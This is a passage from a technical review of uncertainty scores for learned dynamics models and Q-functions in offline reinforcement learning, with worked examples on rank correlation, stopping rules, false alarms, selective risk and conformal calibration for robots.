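*Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, by Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020), also uses Monte Carlo values and rank correlation, but it computes the correlations across whole policies. The researchers trained 256 policies on each of ten simulated tasks, varying the algorithm and its settings. They ran every policy for 100 episodes to get its actual value, then compared that value with the one a learned Q-function predicted at the start of a run.

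A high rank correlation here means that the Q-functions can be used to identify the better policies, but it doesn't show where any one Q-function is wrong. If every Q-function were too high by 100 in the same dangerous states but accurate at the start of a run, the policies would still be ranked correctly.

The study provides evidence about value error at the level of policies. The Q-functions learned during training overestimated value on all the tasks, most of all for D4PG, the only algorithm that doesn't keep its policy close to the recorded behavior. On the humanoid tasks, D4PG's policies had the highest predicted values but performed worst. Retraining the Q-functions by fitted Q-evaluation greatly reduced the overestimation, though D4PG's Q-functions remained the least accurate. The average one-step mismatch was clearly worse than the predicted starting value at ranking policies, as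 the analysis by Fujimoto and colleagues would suggest.

So value estimates tend to be less accurate for policies that depart further from the data. This agrees with the reasoning behind distance scores, but the evidence compares algorithms, and policies that depart from the data also give the optimizer more room to exploit mistakes in the Q-function.

### A distance penalty that reaches earlier states

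Shrestha, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *DeepAveragers*, put a distance penalty where it can affect values at earlier states. Their method turns the recorded data into a finite table and solves it exactly. For a state s and action a, it finds the k nearest recorded states in which the agent took the same action. The predicted reward is the average over these neighbors of

rᵢ − C · d(s, sᵢ),

where rᵢ is the neighbor's reward, d the straight-line distance and C the size of the penalty. The predicted next state is one of the neighbors' recorded next states, chosen at random.

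Because the penalty is part of the reward, solving for the values passes it back to earlier states. Suppose k = 1, C = 5, and the nearest recorded match to the policy's action at B is at a distance of 2. The method subtracts 10 from the value at B and therefore 9.9 from the value at A. For a fixed policy, the difference between the values solved with and without the penalty would give an uncertainty score for value without an ensemble.

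The accompanying theorem limits how much worse the resulting policy can be than the best possible one. With high probability, the loss is at most

2(L · d̄ + Q_max · e) / (1 − γ).

L limits how fast a one-step update of the learned values can change with distance, d̄ is the largest average distance from any state-action pair to its k neighbors, Q_max is the largest learned value, and e is a sampling error that shrinks as k grows. With γ = 0.99, L = 1 and d̄ = 0.1, the distance term alone allows a loss of 20. Because d̄ is a worst case over all states and actions, the bound can't show which states have large value errors. Like the bound on dynamics error, it also depends on an unknown L.

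Shrestha and colleagues tested the penalty by the rewards their policies earned. On CartPole, a simple balancing task, policies trained with no penalty (C = 0) were extremely poor, even with 100,000 recorded transitions. With a very large C, the policy stayed close to the data, which worked when the data came from a good policy and failed when they came from random or mixed ones. Performance was about the same across a wide range of C between these extremes. Distance therefore probably identifies unreliable values, but the experiment doesn't compare the penalty with value error.

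### Scores from the weights of a single network

Sketched curvature, or SCOD, computes an uncertainty score for a network after training, and it can be applied to a Q-function. It asks how far the output at x could move if the weights changed in ways that the training data barely constrain. In simplified form,

U(x) = J(x) (H + λI)⁻¹ J(x)ᵀ,

where J(x) contains the slopes of the output with respect to the weights, H adds up the products JᵀJ over the training data, and λ is a small constant. For a network with a single weight w and output wx, training inputs of 1 and 2 give H = 5. With λ = 1, the score is 0.17 at x = 1 and 1.5 at x = 3. A real network has far too many weights to store H, so the method keeps a compressed version, the sketch.

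For a Q-function, this calculation treats the training targets as correct. At A in the chain, the score is low because plentiful data tightly constrain the output, even though the resulting value is wrong by 9.9. The method would need some way to carry uncertainty back from B.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) estimates the chance that a sequence of robot skills will succeed by multiplying the skills' Q-functions, and adds uncertainty quantification to the planner. Its hypotheses concern task success, longer tasks and planning. As with the pouring robot, better plans would be only indirect evidence that the uncertainty tracks the true errors.

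### Universal value-function uncertainties

Zanger and colleagues designed UVU to carry uncertainty about later states back to earlier ones. It builds on random network distillation, in which one network has fixed random weights and a second network learns to copy its outputs on the training data. The copy is good on familiar inputs and poor elsewhere, so the difference between the two outputs serves as an uncertainty score. The distillation score is myopic, meaning that it reflects uncertainty about the current input but not about the states that follow.

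UVU keeps the fixed random network g but trains the second network, u, as a value function for the invented reward

g(s, a) − γ g(s′, a′).

The correct value function for this reward is g. The learner can recover g only if the data cover what the policy will do later. The score is (u − g)². In the chain, suppose g(B) = 1 and u(B) stays at 3 because B isn't in the data. Training sets u(A) to g(A) − 0.99 × 1 + 0.99 × 3, so u(A) − g(A) = 1.98. The gap of 2 at B carries back to A, discounted by 0.99, as a value error would be.

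For infinitely wide networks, Zanger and colleagues prove that half the expected squared gap equals the variance of an ensemble of Q-functions. In this limit, a single network with M outputs has the same distribution of scores as an ensemble of M + 1 separate networks. On a longer chain, an ensemble of 128 Q-functions and a 128-output UVU model produced similar patterns of uncertainty.

A score that matches an ensemble's variance does not necessarily match the value error. In the same theorem, the rewards appear in the formula for the ensemble's average prediction but not in the formula for its variance. Two tasks with the same recorded states and actions but different rewards therefore get the same uncertainty for a given policy, even if their value errors are very different. Similarly, the variance of a Gaussian-process dynamics model with fixed hyperparameters depends on the recorded states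 and actions but not on the observed next states.

The main experiment measured task success. An agent in a small grid world had to open a door of a given color. It had learned from recordings of an otherwise expert policy that always failed on certain tasks, such as opening doors on the north wall. The agent could reject the tasks with the highest uncertainty before attempting them. The table gives average returns for the smallest and largest grids.

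| How the agent rejected tasks | Return, grid size 5 | Return, grid size 10 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 5.50 | 3.39 |
| Random network distillation | 3.94 | 2.25 |
| Ensemble of 3 | 8.69 | 4.64 |
| Ensemble of 35 | 10.58 | 6.53 |
| UVU | 10.54 | 6.72 |

UVU did about as well as 35 networks. Plain random network distillation did worse than rejecting tasks at random. The researchers had expected that familiarity alone would not be enough, because the recordings contain most combinations of task and layout, but the recording policy handled some better than others. That explains a result near the random level, but not one below it. A variant with an added prior for the invented reward reached 10.41 and 5.64.

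Rejecting the right tasks is better evidence than an ordinary return because it requires the score to be higher where the agent will fail. But an agent can fail without any value error. If it correctly predicts a return of zero, it should still reject the task.

### A direct test against Monte Carlo values

*Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026) compares value uncertainty with measured value error. The Q-function takes an index as an extra input and adds a different fixed random function to its output for each index, so its predictions vary somewhat across indices. Training cancels these functions on the data, and the standard deviation across indices is the uncertainty score. All indices share one network for the average value, so the method lies between a single model and an ensemble. In the preferred design, the random functions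 approximate a Gaussian process with an adjustable length scale.

The researchers froze two partly trained policies, one for swinging up a pole on a cart and one for making a cheetah run, and trained only the Q-functions. For each task, they chose six body configurations, from common to very unusual, and varied one velocity over 20 values in each. They estimated the true value at each of these 120 points from 16 runs of up to 2,500 steps, or up to 4.8 million simulator steps per task. They computed the linear correlation between the uncertainty score and the absolute error in value, averaged over three training runs.

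The test compared two ways of training. Ordinary training mixes the random functions into the reward, where they act as noise that spreads through the values. The new method learns the reward and the leftover random part separately. On the cartpole, its scores correlated more strongly with value error across the length scales tested, and more reliably ranked unusual states above common ones. So the way a method carries uncertainty back through time affects how well its scores track error, even when the local uncertainty comes from the same source.

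The test is small for judging a score in general. Neighboring velocities are likely to have similar values and errors, so 120 points provide much less evidence than 120 independent states would. The configurations also range from common to rare by design, so a score could correlate well with error just by separating common configurations from rare ones, as with correlations pooled over time steps.

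The measured errors may also be unreliable, because the Monte Carlo values use a discount of 0.99 while the paper's shared training settings list 0.998. A steady reward of 1 per step is worth 100 at 0.99 and 500 at 0.998, so if the Q-functions in this test used 0.998, much of the measured error would come from the different discounts. The test probably used 0.99 throughout, though, because Diaz-Bone and colleagues report that the new method's predictions follow the Monte Carlo values more closely, which would be surprising if the discounts differed.

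The Q-functions were also trained on the frozen policy's own behavior. An offline agent, by contrast, has to value a policy that differs from the one that produced its data, and Fujimoto and colleagues found the largest value errors in that setting.

### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies measures how value error correlates across states with distance to the data, data density or Gaussian-process variance when the policy being evaluated differs from the one that collected the data. The experiment would take little extra work or computation. Fujimoto and colleagues' setup already has offline data, a different target policy and true values from simulator runs, and lacks only the uncertainty scores. Since their simulator and policies are deterministic, one run per state is enough to compute its true value. Running 1,000 steps from each of a thousand states would take a million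 simulator steps, the size of a typical D4RL dataset.

The researcher should take states from both the recordings and runs of the new policy. At each state, they would compute the true value, the value error and every score, including UVU and, for comparison, an ensemble of Q-functions. They should also include two simple baselines, the size of the predicted value, because large values leave room for large errors, and the number of steps left in the run. They should compute rank correlations both over all states and among states at the same step.

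Each myopic score should enter the comparison twice, once at the state itself and once as a discounted sum over the states that follow:

U_V(s) = Σ γᵗ U(sₜ, aₜ).

If most value error comes from later states, as in the chain, the summed版 score should rank errors much better. The sum could use states from the simulator runs, which would show the score's best possible performance, or states predicted by a learned dynamics model, which are all an offline agent has. The difference between the two results would show how much worse the score ranks errors when predicted runs drift back to familiar states, as Berger and colleagues saw in image-based models.

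## What a measured correlation is worth as a signal to stop

A stopping rule depends only on which states score above its threshold. Rank correlation depends on the order of all the states, including those that would never trigger a stop. A score's correlation with true error can therefore greatly overstate or understate how well the score works as a stopping rule.

### Order near the threshold

Suppose ten states have dynamics errors of 1 to 10, and a score puts them in perfect order except that the worst state gets the fifth-lowest score. From the lowest score to the highest, the errors are 1, 2, 3, 4, 10, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9. The worst state is five places too low and five other states are one place too high, so Σd² = 25 + 5 = 30 and

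ρ = 1 − 6 · 30 / (10 · 99) = 0.82.

This correlation is as good as most of those measured on the simulated robots. But a rule that stops the agent at the three states with the highest uncertainty scores would stop it at errors of 7, 8 and 9 and let it continue into the state with an error of 10. The rule would have to stop at six of the ten states to include that one.

A score could rank the three worst states correctly but reverse the other seven, so that the errors, in order of increasing score, run 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 8, 9, 10. Its rank correlation with the errors is only 0.32, but a rule that stops on the three highest scores catches exactly the three worst states.

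Feature collapse would cause mistakes like the misplaced state in the first example, because a network that represents an unfamiliar input almost the same way as a familiar one gives it a low uncertainty score. A few such states among thousands would barely change the correlation.

### Counting false alarms

Dangerous states are usually rare, so most alarms are false even when the score is good. Suppose 100 of 10,000 states are dangerous, and a rule flags 80% of them and 10% of the safe ones. It raises 80 correct alarms and 990 false ones, so about 7.5% of its alarms are correct, and it still misses 20 dangerous states.

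These rates are realistic for scores in this field. Of the penalties that Lu and colleagues tested, ensemble variance was best at detecting the worst 1% of errors in replay, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.93 and an average precision of 0.27. If the scores of dangerous and safe states followed Gaussians of equal width, a penalty with that area would catch 79% of dangerous states at a false-positive rate of 10%, almost the same as in the example. Its average precision would be about 0.30, close to the measured 0.27.

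An average precision of 0.27 is an average across thresholds, so the share of alarms that are right at any one threshold can differ from 27%. At strict thresholds, most alarms are right but most dangerous states are missed, while at loose ones most dangerous states are caught but most alarms are false. Under the same Gaussian assumption, a rule whose alarms are right 27% of the time would catch only about 43 of the 100 dangerous states.

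Stopping is harder to get right for a robot that has to finish a task, because it checks the score at every step. If false alarms were independent, with a 10% chance at each step, only about 3 in 100,000 safe runs of 100 steps would finish without one. For 90% of safe runs to finish, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.1% per step, and a score with an area of 0.93 would then flag only about 16% of dangerous states. In practice, false alarms tend to cluster because neighboring states have similar scores, so more safe runs would finish than this calculation suggests. Tests of a stopping rule should count false alarms per run as well as per state.

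### The error that remains when the agent continues

Selective risk is the average error, or the share of dangerous states, among the states where the agent continues. Koul and colleagues took the measure from research on classifiers that can decline to answer. For a score U, a threshold τ and N test states with errors eᵢ,

share continued = (1/N) Σ 1[U(xᵢ) ≤ τ]

selective risk = Σ 1[U(xᵢ) ≤ τ] eᵢ / Σ 1[U(xᵢ) ≤ τ],

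where 1[·] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Plotting the risk against the share continued, for every threshold, shows how much error the agent avoids by giving up a given amount of activity. In the example with 10,000 states, the agent continues in 8,930, of which 20 are dangerous. The rule cuts the share of dangerous states from 1% to 0.22% and gives up 10.7% of the states to do so.

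The two ten-state scores show why the whole curve matters:

| Highest scores that trigger a stop | Average error left, ρ = 0.82 | Worst error left, ρ = 0.82 | Average error left, ρ = 0.32 | Worst error left, ρ = 0.32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | 10 | 5.5 | 10 |
| 3 | 4.4 | 10 | 4.0 | 7 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 10 | 5.0 | 7 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 4 | 5.5 | 7 |

The score with the lower correlation is better for an agent that can stop three times, and the other is better for one that can stop six times. A single summary, such as the area under the curve, would not show this. The average error can also be misleading. With three stops, the averages in the table differ by only 0.4, although one rule has missed the worst state. If a single bad prediction can break the robot, risk should be measured by counting dangerous states rather than averaging the errors.

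A small risk per state can also add up over a run. If dangerous states occurred independently, a 0.22% risk at each step would give a 20% chance of meeting at least one in 100 steps, compared with 63% without the rule. If errors came in bursts, they would affect fewer runs.

### Thresholds from distances within the dataset

A researcher without measured errors can set a threshold from the training data alone. Qiao and colleagues do this when they use SUMO, their nearest-neighbor score, to end simulated rollouts. They rejected a fixed number because the spread and dimension of the data differ between datasets. Instead, they compute each recorded transition's distance dᵢ to its nearest neighbor among the others and set the threshold to

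ε = α · maxᵢ log(1 + dᵢ),

where α is an adjustable factor. With α = 1, the rule never flags a recorded transition.

The maximum depends on a single record. If almost every recorded transition has a neighbor within a distance of 1 but one faulty record is 50 away from the rest, the rule will accept any prediction within 50 of the data. The factor α also has a larger effect on the permitted distance than its value suggests, because it multiplies a logarithm. Here, α = 2 raises that distance from 50 to 2,600, and α = 0.5 lowers it to about 6.

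Qiao and colleagues also prove that the truncated model can overstate a policy's return by at most √(ε/2) times the largest possible return, plus terms for differences in starting states. This bound is uninformative once ε reaches 2, which corresponds to a distance of 6.4. The proof also treats the score as the cross entropy, although the two are different quantities.

A threshold set at a quantile of the distances is less sensitive to odd records. With a million transitions, a threshold at the 99th percentile flags the 10,000 most isolated ones, and one faulty record makes almost no difference. Wanjari's penalty also starts at a quantile (30%), but a stopping rule would need a much higher one.

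Consecutive steps of a recording are close together, so most transitions have a near-copy as their nearest neighbor. This affects the threshold whether it is a maximum or a quantile. A new run by the same policy has no such copies in the data, so a rule set at the 99th percentile will probably flag far more than 1% of the run's steps. Measuring each distance only to transitions from other recordings would fix this.

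Both methods control how often the rule flags familiar transitions. Neither uses a measured error, so a researcher can't use them to find out how many wrong predictions fall below the threshold.

### Thresholds in the units of the error

If a score estimates the size of the error, the threshold can be a physical tolerance, such as the clearance between a foot and a step. On the ANYmal robot, ensemble disagreement was much smaller than the actual error, and the gap grew with forecast length, so Singh fitted a separate multiplier for each length. The multiplier needed to match one-sigma coverage was 6.6 for one step and 31 for 100 steps. A disagreement of 0.01 would therefore imply a typical error of about 0.07 at one step and 0.31 at 100 steps. With a tolerance of 0.2, the robot would accept the one-step prediction and reject the 100-step plan. The multiplier can't correct a bad ranking among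 forecasts of the same length, because it scales all their scores equally.

When Singh fitted the multipliers on nine recordings and tested them on the tenth, one-sigma coverage for the published model was close to its target at every forecast length. But at 100 steps, two-sigma coverage was only 84%, against a target of 95%. Errors beyond two sigma were about three times as common as they should have been (16% against 5%), and these are the most important errors for a stopping rule to anticipate.

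For models that Singh trained and tested on separate recordings, one-sigma coverage over all the recordings together was 67% at 100 steps, almost exactly on target, but the multipliers gave acceptable coverage in only 72 of 180 individual checks. A multiplier that is right on average can therefore be wrong for a robot's current run.

### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration sets the multiplier so that it comes with a guarantee. Suppose a model predicts a spread σ(x), and a researcher has n calibration transitions with known errors. The researcher computes the ratio Rᵢ = eᵢ/σ(xᵢ) for each one, sorts the ratios and takes the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the multiplier q. Here α is the acceptable failure rate. For a new transition,

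P(e ≤ q · σ(x)) ≥ 1 − α.

With 99 calibration transitions and α = 0.1, q is the 90th smallest ratio. If the new transition is of the same kind as the others, its ratio is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions in the combined list, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This holds even if the errors aren't Gaussian or the model is bad, though a bad model gets a large q. The agent can stop whenever q · σ(x) exceeds its tolerance.

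The Jenga system's conformal threshold limits false alarms, whereas this multiplier limits how often the error is larger than predicted.

The guarantee holds on average over all transitions, including those where the agent stops. If the agent continues on half of them, all the failures could be in that half, making its failure rate 20% instead of 10%. The failure rate can also be higher in some conditions than the average shows.

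*Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (Marques and Berenson, 2026) demonstrated this on a simulated robot that moves in a plane. Parts of each map were slippery, so the robot moved further there than its model predicted. The model assumed normal ground everywhere, so its predicted spread was no wider on the slippery parts. The target was for 90% of true next states to fall inside the predicted region. The table gives the range over four maps.

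| Calibration | Source of calibration data | Coverage, normal ground | Coverage, slippery ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90% | 6% |
| One multiplier | Test map | 100% | 62–72% |
| Multipliers by position, velocity and action | Test map | 91% | 93–94% |
| Multipliers by camera view, velocity and action | Other three maps | 90–91% | 91–94% |

Scaling the model's spread by a single multiplier made its uncertainty regions too small on slippery ground and far too large on normal ground, where the typical region had 40 to 53 times the volume of an ideal one. A robot using these regions would stop needlessly on normal ground and still underestimate its prediction error on slippery ground. No single multiplier can correct this, because the model's spread did not rank the two surfaces correctly.

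Marques and Berenson's method, in the last row, learns the ranking from measured errors. A decision tree divides the calibration transitions into groups with similar errors, based on a compressed view of the ground ahead, the robot's velocity and its action. Each group then gets its own multiplier from transitions not used to build the tree. The multiplier is in effect a new uncertainty score that needs only one dynamics model. The guarantee holds on average within each group. Marques and Berenson note that no finite dataset can guarantee it for every individual input unless the predicted regions are uselessly large.

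### When the calibration data no longer match

All these guarantees assume exchangeability, which means that the calibration transitions and the new one are equally likely to occur in any order. The guarantees can still hold in conditions that the robot's dynamics model never learned, as long as the calibration data include those conditions. The slippery ground that Marques and Berenson describe as "out of distribution" was outside the model's training distribution, but their calibration data contained plenty of it. They state that the robot must have crossed some ice before the method can warn it about ice.

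Calibrating the model on normal ground alone would have changed almost nothing, because its uncalibrated coverage there was already 90%. On slippery ground, the model would still have covered only about 6% of outcomes, despite a formal guarantee of 90%.

Exchangeability is especially hard to satisfy in offline reinforcement learning, because the calibration transitions come from the old policy and the agent will follow a new one. Even with a fixed policy, a stopping rule or a planner that avoids uncertain states changes which states the robot visits. Long forecasts are also a problem. After the first step, Marques and Berenson's planner has to use a map to reconstruct what the camera would see, and they don't claim that plans longer than one step are safe.

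Consecutive transitions in a recording are not exchangeable with those of a new run either, so Singh treats each recording as one calibration example. A 95% guarantee then needs at least 19 recordings, and the ANYmal data contain ten. With n < 19 recordings, position (n + 1) · 0.95 is past the end of the list.

### Is a good ranking enough?

If representative calibration data are available, a score can support a good stopping rule even if all it does well is rank states by error. For example, disagreement that is 30 times too small does no harm when the researcher sets the threshold from measured errors. Collecting enough dangerous states is difficult, however, because they are rare. To estimate a catch rate of 80% with a standard error of about 4 percentage points, a researcher needs 100 independent dangerous states. If 1% of states are dangerous, that takes 10,000 states with known errors.

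Frequent false alarms may also be acceptable. In the example with 1,070 alarms, suppose each stop takes a minute of an operator's time and each dangerous state that the robot enters requires an hour of repairs. Without the rule, the 100 dangerous states require 6,000 minutes of repairs. With it, the stops take 1,070 minutes and repairs after the 20 missed states take 1,200, for a total of 2,270. The rule saves time whenever repairs after a dangerous state take more than about 13 times as long as a stop, even though more than 90% of its alarms are false. This assumes that stopping is safe, which it may not be for a robot in mid-stride.

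The size of the score matters when a threshold has to carry over to conditions where nobody has measured the errors. Even a change in the score's implementation can make an old threshold wrong. Lu and colleagues found that the distributions of maximum predicted variance and maximum pairwise difference shifted when they changed the number of networks, partly because a larger set tends to have a larger maximum. They also report that the released code for *MOReL* calculates its uncertainty threshold differently from the paper. A score in the same units as the error avoids some of these problems because its threshold can be a physical tolerance. But that score can also be too high or too low in new conditions, as it was on the slippery ground.

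A large dynamics error isn't always harmful. Lu and colleagues' detection test labels the worst 1% of errors as bad however small they are, so a very accurate model has as many "bad" transitions as a poor one. If only a fifth of the 100 dangerous states in the example would cause damage, and the rule caught those at the same rate, 16 of its 1,070 alarms would prevent damage. A small error can also be enough to make a robot hit an obstacle. Marques and Berenson's planner checks whether the predicted region overlaps an obstacle, so it can accept a wide region on open ground and reject a narrow one next to a wall.

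In simulated rollouts, where a bad prediction can't damage anything, it may be better not to stop. Lu and colleagues suggest penalizing uncertain transitions and letting the rollout continue, because the model often recovered after a large error. They used 20-step rollouts, a penalty based on ensemble standard deviation, and one setting for all 12 datasets. Their average return was 49.0, compared with 34.2 for *MOPO*, which used rollouts of at most five steps. The penalty and its weighting also differed from *MOPO*'s, so longer rollouts may explain only part of the gain.

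Qiao and colleagues' results are weak evidence for the opposite. Their modified MOReL ends rollouts at the threshold, while the original applies a penalty. With SUMO as the score, the modified version had an average return of 80.3 over 15 datasets, against 75.1 for the original. But the two versions also train their policies with different algorithms, and the difference was only 1.5 points with the original ensemble score.
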